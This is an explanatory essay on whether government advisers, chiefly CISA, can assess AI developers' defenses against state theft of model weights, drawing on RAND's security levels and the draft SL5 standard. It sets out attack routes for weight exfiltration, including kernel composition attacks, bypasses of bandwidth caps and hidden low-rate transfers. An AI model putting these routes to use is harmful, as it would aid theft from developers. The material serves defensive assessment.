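# Can government security advisers assess defenses against state theft of AI model weights?

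## What it means to assess the protection of model weights

Model weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until an AI model performs well. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly keep these files private. The best-resourced intelligence services have good reason to want them.

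Governments advise companies on security, often for free. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does much of this work. Most of the advice deals with commodity threats, which are attacks that use widely available tools against any poorly defended target. A security assessment is an outside judgment of whether defenses would stop a specified attacker. For model weights, that attacker may be a foreign intelligence service, so the assessor needs different knowledge, and different evidence that the defenses work, than for commodity threats.

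### What a thief gets

Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a nonprofit US research organization. RAND argued for guarding the weights first because they hold the result of every costly step: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. Running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Stealing a model saves even more than this comparison suggests because the training figures leave out talent and infrastructure, as Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on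 who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model, recommends serving it on 64 or more accelerators (specialized AI chips). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) therefore treats possession of weights as necessary but not sufficient. The hardware requirement shuts out hobbyists but would be little obstacle to a government with its own data centers.

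Such a government would want the weights partly to save time. A rival that stole frontier weights could erase years of technological advantage, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. Theft also removes the developer's oversight. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that misused its Claude models, which it could do because those models run on a closed system it oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. No one can recall a stolen copy, and retraining can remove its refusals. Attackers may also be able to find flaws in private models by studying similar, openly published ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A stolen copy of the private model itself would presumably be more useful for this.

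The most valuable model weights may belong to a model that no customer has ever used. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes as a primary case a developer that is close to fully automating AI research and whose best model is more valuable for developing its successors than for serving the public.

The size of frontier weight files favors the defender. They run to terabytes, and at a steady megabyte per second a single terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to leave a building. That gives a watchful network team time to notice, and hardware that caps the outgoing flow can make the theft impractical. Size doesn't protect the ideas behind a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a valuable training technique can leak in a casual conversation. They add that such a technique helps only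 a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability".

### How theft differs from distillation

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. The copier sends many questions to the target model, usually through the same service that paying customers use, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. The copier gets only an imitation, has to pay for the training, and can copy only models that the developer has put into service. Someone who steals the weights gets the exact model, whether or not it has been released.

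Distillation is also better documented than the theft of weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. US security agencies also issued a joint advisory on the practice in September 2026. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story of autumn 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many such cases, while few thefts of weights are publicly known.

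RAND counts distillation among the ways to steal a model because it set out to cover mimicry as well as copying. But assessing defenses against distillation is a separate job from assessing defenses against weight theft. Developers counter distillation by checking who their customers are and monitoring what they ask, while they prevent weight theft by securing storage, networks, chips, buildings and staff. An adviser's skill at spotting fake accounts is therefore not evidence that they can assess weight security.

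### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND grades attacks by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, to match each grade. The grades are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical case | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
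| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

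The gap between OC4 and OC5 operations is larger than their budgets suggest. An OC4 operation can draw on vast existing infrastructure, legal cover and the interception of communications, and the leading states can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. An OC5 operation can also use access that a state has built up over decades. The services that can mount OC5 operations are the top-tier state attackers.

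RAND then listed 38 "attack vectors", or routes by which an attacker could advance toward the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting unpatched software; a stock of undisclosed flaws |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff; cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Hidden backdoors in its products |
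| Bypassing security altogether | 3 | Wrong settings; a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; model extraction; distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading signals that equipment leaks |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampered equipment; vendors who hold information |
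| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; placing a job candidate |

The 15 vectors in the first four rows are routine concerns in digital security, and the experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about them. Their opinions diverged widely on the 18 vectors in the last four rows. They also agreed much more about weak attackers than about OC4 and OC5. An assessor could therefore rely least on expert consensus where a state would have the greatest advantage over other thieves.

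To match defenses to security levels, RAND asked its experts to score how feasible each attack vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 protection. The scheme introduces a defense against each vector at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals has no reason to defend against them.

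Each score describes a single operation, and RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the odds. The arithmetic is unforgiving. If one attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which comes to 64% for 20 attempts. (The 5% is only for illustration.)

The levels build on one another. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice carried out everywhere. SL3 lets staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave, and the company uses confidential computing, which shields data while a chip is working on it. SL5 puts weights that are not in production use on a completely isolated network. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Its definitions are more tentative at SL5, where the attackers are strongest.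 An SL1 to SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. RAND also warned that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

### Where the developers stand

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Plans since then include the draft SL5 standard and a design for purpose-built facilities in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, whose tradeoffs include limited connectivity and fixed software. Turning that design into a working data center would take considerably more work.

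Public evidence about how well developers protect their weights today is indirect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public security commitment. Research suggests that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Protection against theft is only one part of those scores, and they measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. In his letters of autumn 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, whose district covers Silicon Valley, was still asking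 the largest developers what attempts to steal their weights they knew of and what defenses they had.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Models can also leak without a break-in, and RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts offers little reassurance, because most intrusions by advanced persistent threats, the patient and well-funded groups that often work for states, last for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

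### Four kinds of assessment

The absence of known thefts proves little, so someone has to examine the defenses directly. Security professionals use "assessment" for at least four activities, which yield very different evidence. Suppose a researcher copied a model's weights to a second, less secure server last spring for an experiment and forgot about the copy.

A questionnaire or site survey is the cheapest kind of assessment. The assessor sends a form, or walks around the building with its manager, and notes what is missing. This works well for basics such as login rules, visitor logs and backup power. But it only covers what the staff believe and what a visitor can see, so it will miss a server that the staff have forgotten.

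An auditor working from a list of controls asks for proof such as settings, logs, contracts and training records. RAND's benchmarks draw on several such lists, including NIST SP 800-171 (federal rules for contractors that hold sensitive information) at SL3 and FedRAMP High (the strictest federal grade for cloud services) at SL4. A clean audit shows that the listed controls existed, at the time, on the systems the auditor examined, but not that they are the right controls against a particular attacker. RAND observes that an overly prescriptive framework may draw attention away from an organization's own needs. An audit will probably also miss a forgotten server if the auditor works from the company's own inventory.

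In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break into an agreed set of systems within an agreed time. Reaching the weights proves that the defenses can be beaten, but failing shows only that these testers found no way in within those limits. They would not find a route through a server outside the agreed set.

A red-team exercise starts from an attacker and a goal. The red team, testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, might get the task of copying a particular weight file out of the company by the methods of a named intelligence service, without the defenders noticing. It can work on people and buildings as well as software, and it tests whether anyone raises the alarm. Such a team has every reason to hunt for a badly guarded copy. The result is still only as good as the imitation. (AI companies also use "red-teaming" for attempts to coax harmful answers out of a model,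 an exercise that has no bearing on whether someone can steal it.)

RAND asks for more review and testing as its security levels rise. Internal reviews suffice at SL1, and outside reviews become mandatory at SL2. SL3 requires continuous penetration testing and an elite external red team with substantial funding and access to design documents and code. At SL4, the testers must try to extract the weights, both by hand and automatically, and RAND wants experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. SL5 adds an ongoing search for crucial undisclosed flaws. In a newsletter on the report, RAND listed third-party red-team exercises among the steps developers could take right away.

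### Why a pass against a weak attacker proves little

Because RAND's grades are cumulative, an OC5 service would defeat any defenses that an OC2 tester defeats. But a company that withstands an OC2 tester might or might not withstand an OC5 service.

One reason is that testers put in far less effort than a state can. Five testers working for four weeks put in 20 person-weeks, or about 0.4 of a working year. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, puts in about 250 times as much, and 1,000 people working for two years put in about 5,000 times as much. Another reason is that a state has more means of attack. It may hold many zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, and it can reuse them at little extra cost. Commercial testers rarely have such a stock. Lawful testers also cannot blackmail an engineer, tap a telephone network or spend three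 years maneuvering an agent into a job.

The company can partly remedy this by giving the testers access that a stronger attacker would have had to win, such as an employee's account or a foothold on an internal machine, and seeing how far they get. RAND's SL3 benchmark moves in this direction by including tests of insider threats and "expanded access" for the red team. Such tests show whether the inner layers of defense hold once the outer one has failed. But the results are useful only if someone has correctly judged what a state could plausibly have obtained.

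Basic assessments are still useful. Capable attackers use cheap routes when they are available, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device. It advises organizations to get the lower levels working properly before they spend heavily on the higher ones. An adviser who finds a missing patch has removed a route that attackers at every level could use. But the resulting certificate does not show whether an organization meets SL4 or SL5.

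Experts disagree about what defenses would be enough against the most capable attackers. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An assessor who reports that a company's defenses would hold against a top-tier intelligence service is taking a side in this dispute and should show the evidence for that conclusion.

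### Conditions for a credible assessment

A body's ability to judge defenses against state theft depends on four conditions, and a serious gap in any of them limits how reliable its assessment can be.

Assessing the protection of model weights requires knowing how particular intelligence services get in, what methods they have used before, and how long they will wait. Much of this information is classified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack the access to classified threat intelligence that governments have. This lack of access is the strongest argument for involving a government.

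Assessors also need to know machine-learning infrastructure, meaning the accelerators, cluster networks, storage, scheduling software and serving systems on which models are trained and run. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations on a customer's premises. In all of them, the weights have to be loaded into working machines, often across many chips at once. An assessor who knows office networks and power stations may not recognize a weak point in a cluster scheduler, or know which restrictions would halt a training run. Even RAND's experts were unsure how feasible the AI-specific attacks are.

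The assessor also needs the skill and permission to test the defenses. Unlike reading policies, breaking into a live cluster takes rare skill and a clear legal basis. The permission has to cover the buildings, the staff, the suppliers, and the cloud provider whose machines hold the weights. An agency may employ excellent hackers whom the law allows to attack only foreign targets.

The last condition is that the company is willing to open its systems to the assessor. A reluctant company is not always being evasive. RAND's 38 attack vectors include vendors with access to information, and an outside assessor who holds a list of a developer's weaknesses poses the same risk, since a thief could steal the list from the assessor's computers and use it to plan an attack. A company may also fear that what it shows an adviser will reach a regulator, a competitor or the press. Where no law compels access,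 the company decides how much the assessor sees and can leave out the weakest parts.

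## The SL5 draft standard: what an assessor would have to check

An assessor with full access to a developer's systems still has to know what to look for. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an attempt to specify this for the highest of RAND's security levels. It is dated March 2026 and appeared online that May as version 0.1.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025, wrote the draft of this voluntary standard. Its leaders are Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, who also heads the Institute for Security and Technology. A small core team works with about 100 specialists from AI developers, data center operators and government security, and a group of senior executives gives direction. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the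 National Security Agency (NSA), with the caveat that being listed does not imply endorsement. The task force could therefore draw on people who defend AI clusters and people who have defended government secrets.

The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It leaves out most ordinary security controls, which the authors plan to add from existing federal baselines, so a company could meet every requirement in the draft and still fail to patch its software properly.

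The requirements protect "covered models", which are the models the company itself decides need SL5 protection. They also extend to research code, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that could help a rival copy the model. An assessor would have to start with the company's list of covered models and check it for omissions, such as a half-trained successor to the flagship model.

### An overlay on federal rules

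The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's general catalog of security controls. Many controls are short requirements with blanks for the organization to fill. One control limits unescorted access to a facility to people with suitable authorization, and the organization decides what counts as suitable. The draft fills this blank with the top level of its own vetting scheme and also requires two authorized people to be present at all times.

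The draft leaves other blanks unfilled. Its control on preventing data theft calls for exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out of the system, but lets the organization choose how often to run them. A company that ran the test once every five years could therefore claim to comply.

A complete version would build on IL6, which the team's Security Level 5 code repositories describe as the Defense Department's standard for cloud providers working with information classified as secret. The rules for buildings come from the intelligence agencies. An experienced federal auditor would recognize the format and much of the vocabulary but find some of the content unfamiliar.

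| Requirements | Long-standing practice | What AI adds | Specialists the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Isolated networks, encryptors, protected cabling | A hard limit on data leaving the machines that hold weights | Engineer of classified networks; engineer who knows the traffic of AI clusters |
| Facilities | Shielded rooms, controlled entry, alarms | Shielded racks for accelerators running covered models | Inspector of secure facilities; electromagnetic emissions engineer |
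| Machines | Validated cryptographic modules, verified startup | Accelerators that keep their own host computer out; encrypted links between chips | Firmware and chip security researcher; programmer of accelerator code |
| People | Background checks, two-person rules | Vetting without government files; researchers who work with weights every day | Background investigator; counterintelligence officer; employment lawyer; AI researcher |
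| Supply chain | Supplier checks, inspection for tampering | Screening of training data for planted content | Hardware forensics specialist; researcher in attacks on machine learning |
| Serving (RAND's design) | One-way links, separated systems | Mathematical proofs about the machinery that runs a model | Formal verification specialist; engineer of serving systems |

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national program, divides the work in much the same way, into hardware, software, personnel and facilities, plus support that spans all four. One person could hardly cover all of it, so a credible assessment of SL5 would need a team.

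### What security agencies have long inspected

The building requirements are the most familiar part of the standard. Covered models must stay inside "Red Zones", which follow a suitable subset of ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' directive for rooms where staff handle their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure that also blocks sound. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. An assessor can check these requirements with a floor plan, a stopwatch and the alarm records.

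Equipment also leaks faint electromagnetic signals that a spy with the right receiver can interpret. Agencies call the countermeasures TEMPEST, and the draft cites a TEMPEST document from 1992. For racks that run covered models, it calls for 100 decibels of shielding between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. An emissions engineer can test this by transmitting a signal on one side of the shield and measuring it on the other. How much shielding AI racks need is less settled, and the draft lists the full specification as an open question.

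Sites may connect to each other only through encryptors in series from at least two manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The encryptors' modules must be validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules. An assessor would check the certificates, then whether the devices run the validated version in the validated configuration. Cables that carry traffic out of a Red Zone from machines that hold the weights must run in hardened or alarmed conduit even when the traffic is encrypted, a stricter rule than the usual one for secure rooms.

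Vetting is also an old skill, but private companies have fewer tools for it than governments do. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's disclosure form for security clearances, and the company checks it against sources it may lawfully use. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The draft says this is probably not enough against a state that recruits agents, and suggests that companies may need government help. Just Security reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways agencies can support AI companies.

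The government's methods would need changes to work at an AI company. Thiergart (2025) argued in the conference talk *Security* that US clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that dividing information as strictly as secret programs do would reduce productivity too much. The draft standard leaves open how to screen foreign staff and how far employers may monitor people in California and Illinois. A former clearance investigator could judge whether the interviews were thorough, but would need a lawyer to determine whether the company could legally have asked more.

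### What the accelerators change

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats data centers for training frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. The technical differences matter more to an assessor. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from NIST and CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, is the fullest official account of them. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already had security guidance. AI centers pack in more accelerators, link them with specialized networks, and often expose a gateway to outside requests.

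In an ordinary server, the main processor and its operating system, together called the host, control the accelerator. An attacker who takes over the host may then be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. The SL5 draft calls for a demanding form of confidential computing, in which the accelerator protects the weights from the host. The accelerator should start only with firmware signed by its manufacturer, block the host from protected memory, decrypt the weights inside the chip, and encrypt any result before it reaches the host.

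The company also needs evidence that each chip is in this protected state. NVIDIA describes a process called attestation, which checks the hardware, the software environment and the state of the accelerator. A separate service checks the results and releases the decryption key only if they pass. An assessor would need to know who runs that service, who can edit its rules, and whether an administrator can release a key by hand. A design paper from Anthropic on confidential inference (running a model inside such protection) also covers the procedure for loading models and the environment where engineers build the protected software, and an assessor would need to check both. If someone plants a backdoor before the company approves and signs the software, attestation will report the altered version as genuine.

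The draft calls for tests on a sample of accelerators before the company accepts them. Testers check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation gives valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Current products would struggle to meet the draft's wider requirements because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on a protected area in the host's processor, and commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. An accelerator can therefore work as its maker describes and still fall short of SL5.

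An attacker can also misuse approved code. Accelerators run small programs called kernels, and kernels that a company has reviewed and found harmless individually might still carry weights out when run in a certain order. For example, one kernel could copy a block of memory and another could write a block to the output. The draft standard calls this a composition attack and describes two promising defenses. Firmware could accept only approved sequences of kernels, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, or the company could merge kernels into larger units and verify each unit as a whole. Judging either defense takes someone who writes accelerator code, and penetration testers of office networks rarely need that skill.

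VentureBeat reports that the links between accelerators in a rack carry a total of 130 terabytes a second in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and 260 in the newer Rubin generation. At those rates a terabyte of weights crosses the rack in roughly 8 or 4 milliseconds, so conventional traffic inspection is unlikely to keep up. The draft instead requires the hardware to encrypt data on these links. An assessor would need to confirm that encryption stays on during real training runs, when engineers are under pressure to recover performance.

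Ordinary audits may skip the layer below the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart and reconfigure a server remotely. It works independently of the main operating system and can install firmware, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of that system. They also warn that accelerators that fail to clear their memory may expose one user's data to the next, and that hardware in large AI centers fails daily or even hourly. An attacker could tamper with any replacement part or recover data from any discarded one, so the assessor would want to trace a few parts from delivery to destruction.

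Researchers complicate all this because fine-tuning a model changes its weights, and studying its inner workings requires reading them. Under the draft, such work runs in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of the network that accept only tested and signed code and prohibit interactive coding. Researchers and AI agents can experiment more freely on the wider SL5 network, away from the weights. An assessor should ask how long it takes to get code signed and how many exceptions managers have granted, because a researcher who waits three days for approval has a strong reason to find a shortcut. Someone who has done this kind of research would spot the likely shortcuts sooner than a compliance auditor.

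The draft's supply chain requirements for hardware largely follow NIST's existing guidance, which calls for keeping an inventory of suppliers, vetting their developers, and inspecting critical parts, including with X-rays. The draft adds new requirements for data. Training data, code and documents from outside must wait in a separate staging area until they pass automated screening, and a person must review what the software flags. The draft acknowledges that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An assessor can therefore confirm that the staging area exists and that nobody bypasses it, but cannot certify that the screening works.

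### Working through a bandwidth cap

The draft's most distinctive network requirement is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The idea rests on a simple sum. For a model with *P* parameters stored at *b* bytes each, on a link capped at *r* bytes a second, the time needed to copy it out is

*t* = (*P* × *b*) / *r*

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up 1 terabyte. Copying them at 1 megabyte a second would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed model size and transfer rate.

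| Case | Time to take one full copy |
|---|---|
| One byte per parameter, one link at 1 MB/s | 11.6 days |
| Thief compresses the weights to half a byte per parameter | 5.8 days |
| Ten enclaves hold copies, each with its own 1 MB/s link, and the thief takes a different tenth from each | 1.2 days |
| Thief uses only a tenth of one link, hidden among normal traffic | 116 days |

An assessor would first have to check whether theft under the cap would take long enough, since state intrusions often go unnoticed for years. A link at 1 megabyte a second carries about 31.5 terabytes in a year, enough for 31 copies of this model. The cap in the draft is meant to prevent theft even when nobody detects the attempt. To stop an undetected thief from finishing one copy within a year, it would have to be about 32 kilobytes a second.

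A cap this low would be hard to work with. If each token of output takes about four bytes, 32 kilobytes a second allows about 8,000 tokens a second, shared among everyone who uses the enclave, compared with 250,000 at the original cap. The draft suggests making better use of the allowance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers out, or by doing more of the analysis inside the enclave. It notes that the method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. It sets no figure for the cap, so an assessor would have to judge whether the company's figure fits its models and its assumed attacker.

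The assessor should next find the device that enforces the cap, confirm that it is installed on the actual cable, learn who can change its settings, and try to send data faster than it allows. If an administrator can raise the limit remotely, an attacker with that administrator's password can too. The device should also stop traffic when it breaks. A replacement cable that bypasses a faulty device would remove the cap.

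The calculation also assumes that the capped link is the only way out. The server management network, the systems that control power and cooling, and technicians' laptops may provide others. The draft allows larger transfers on encrypted drives, and a single drive can hold the whole terabyte. So the assessor has to check who signs drives out, who holds the keys, and whether one person could obtain both a drive and its key.

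The cap does not protect copies of the weights stored outside the enclave. Training jobs frequently save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished weights. Thiergart also said in 2025 that some weights were still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. An assessor would need to search storage systems for such files without relying on the company's inventory.

Even a perfect cap does little to protect the ideas behind a model, which Thiergart said can amount to a couple of lines of code. At 1 megabyte a second, a 10-kilobyte file leaves in a hundredth of a second. For these secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central defense, which means limiting how many people and systems ever hold the complete idea. Assessing that mostly means studying how teams share information.

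### RAND's design for running finished models

A cap has to work alongside messy research. RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centers has a narrower purpose, which is to run a trained model for users who need very strong protection, such as national security and emergency response agencies.

The design divides the system into strictly separate partitions, so that breaking into one does not give an attacker access to the rest. Data moves between partitions through data diodes, devices that physically carry signals in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a detector at the other, with nothing that could send a signal back. An inspector can confirm this by examining the diode, without any knowledge of AI.

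A model that answers questions must still send its answers out, though, and a one-way outbound link could also carry weights. Security therefore depends heavily on the protocols that control what may cross between partitions. RAND proposes verifying these protocols formally, which means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property, whereas ordinary testing checks only some cases. RAND also wants developers to trace the design from the first concept down to the circuit and to leave out every feature the facility doesn't need.

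When a defense relies on formal proof, someone trained in the method has to check that the proven property is the one that matters. For example, a proof that every message has the correct format does not rule out weights hidden inside correctly formatted answers. The specialist must also check that the finished chips and software match the verified design, and that the design's assumptions hold in the building. A serving engineer should then confirm that the stripped-down system can do useful work, since operators who find it unusable may add features that the proof does not cover.

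RAND's design relies on fixed software, which limits its commercial use but would help an assessor, because an assessment stays valid longer when little changes. A developer that revises its serving code every week would give the assessor a new system to check each time. RAND argues that operators could build such a facility today with proven technologies, but its recommended next steps are detailed design and prototyping. For now, an assessor can review the plans, but would need a working facility to see whether staff maintain the separation when something breaks at night.

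### Why the draft is not yet an assessment method

To assess a system against a standard, an assessor needs to know not only the requirements but also which evidence would show that they are met, how many samples to take, how strong the testers must be, and what result counts as a failure. NIST SP 800-53A, the companion to NIST's main catalog of federal controls, contains assessment procedures for those controls. The procedures can help with the underlying text but were not written for the SL5 additions. For example, an assessor who reads that accelerators must resist tampering still has to decide how long a laboratory should attack one, and with what equipment, before calling it resistant.

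Several requirements also lack the details an assessor would need to pass or fail a company. Besides the bandwidth threshold, the SL5 draft standard leaves open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It says companies should test a sample of accelerators but not how large the sample should be.

Under version 0.1 of the SL5 draft standard, the company's chief security officer or site manager certifies that the facility complies. The draft standard asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification is quick and keeps sensitive plans inside the company, but the certifier may also have built the defenses and may answer to executives who want to meet a launch date.

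Much of the architecture has had little testing. The Task Force is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers, according to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training program. These could show whether the pieces work together, but without valuable weights or a real launch schedule they would be a weak test of how people behave. Suitable accelerators may not be available in time. The authors don't know whether encryptors can protect long-distance links against a top-tier state, and if they can't, training one model across several sites might become impractical. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model at all under SL5.

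Guo and Tomlinson found that AI data center security lacks established standards and best practices. Their own draft, open for comment until September 25, 2026, covers the computing environment but leaves buildings, staff and suppliers to separate work. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) included a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 overlay and one from RAND on SL3. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers on their present course will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate much of AI research.

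Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. These rankings call for some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND had independent reviewers check for that bias. The incomplete requirements in the SL5 draft are separate evidence that such protocols and specifications are needed.

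One proposal would give outsiders continuous evidence instead of a report from a single visit. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes linking attestations from individual components with tamper-evident cameras and entry logs, then sharing the resulting proofs with third parties. The proofs might reveal a server swap or an unexplained visit that happened months after the assessors left. But assessors would then depend on the chips that sign the proofs, so a laboratory would first have to establish how well those chips withstand an attacker who has physical possession of one.

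## CISA: security advisers and free assessments for companies

Judging SL5 defenses would take a team of specialists and, for the chips, a laboratory. A company can email CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, for more general help. The agency offers free visits, surveys, scans and, occasionally, a simulated attack. It designed these voluntary services mainly for owners of critical infrastructure, such as water utilities and power companies.

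| Service | What it examines | Who does the work | Time | Threat it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assist Visit | Little; it introduces CISA | Protective security adviser | One visit | None in particular |
| Infrastructure Survey Tool | Entrances, guards, cameras, lighting, outside dependencies | Protective security adviser with the owner | One survey, which the owner can request | Intruders, vehicle attacks, outages |
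| Vulnerability scanning | Machines that anyone on the internet can reach | Mostly automated | Continuous, with weekly reports | Attackers looking for known flaws |
| Cyber Infrastructure Survey | More than 80 controls around one critical service | Cybersecurity adviser with the company's staff | About 2.5 to 4 hours | Common attacks |
| Cybersecurity Performance Goals | Baseline security practices | The company, with an adviser's help if it wants | Up to the company | Commonly observed attacks |
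| Red team | Networks, cloud accounts and the defenders' response | CISA's own testers | About eight months in a 2023 exercise | State hackers using known methods |

### Visits and site surveys

Contact often begins with an Assist Visit. A protective security adviser, the CISA field officer who deals with buildings and sites, meets the managers, explains how their facility fits into its sector, and tells them what else the agency offers. CISA's *Assist Visits* describes the work as coordination, outreach, training and education. The visit does not assess the company's security.

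The site survey is more thorough. The adviser and the owner fill in a web-based form, the Infrastructure Survey Tool. Cyber vulnerability is one of its many categories. The others include the building's outer shell, parking, vehicle access, guards, alarms and cameras, access control, lighting, how managers run security, and which outside services the site depends on (CISA, 2025).

According to CISA's *Infrastructure Survey Tool* (2023), the owner receives a written report and a dashboard that scores the site, compares it with similar facilities, and shows how improvements would change the score. The information is eligible for a federal program that protects it from public disclosure, which should ease a company's fear of press coverage. The Department of Homeland Security may still use the information for analysis and incident management, so there is a copy on a government system that a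 foreign intelligence service could also target.

CISA's *Security Advisors* describes protective security advisers as trained experts in protecting critical infrastructure and reducing vulnerabilities. Their regional colleagues include chemical plant inspectors, and CISA lists help against homemade bombs alongside the site survey. This background suits the threats that most infrastructure sites face, but it gives no reason to expect that an adviser could recognize a tampered accelerator or test electromagnetic shielding. In a federal filing, CISA says that advisers' assessments collect "basic, high-level information" and data on an organization's dependencies.

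### Scans, questionnaires and performance goals

Cybersecurity advisers do the equivalent job for networks. They introduce companies to CISA's services and also carry out assessments. According to a CISA presentation, advisers use the first meeting to gauge a company's interest and learn what it needs. They may then suggest software for a self-assessment against published standards, or the more structured Cyber Infrastructure Survey.

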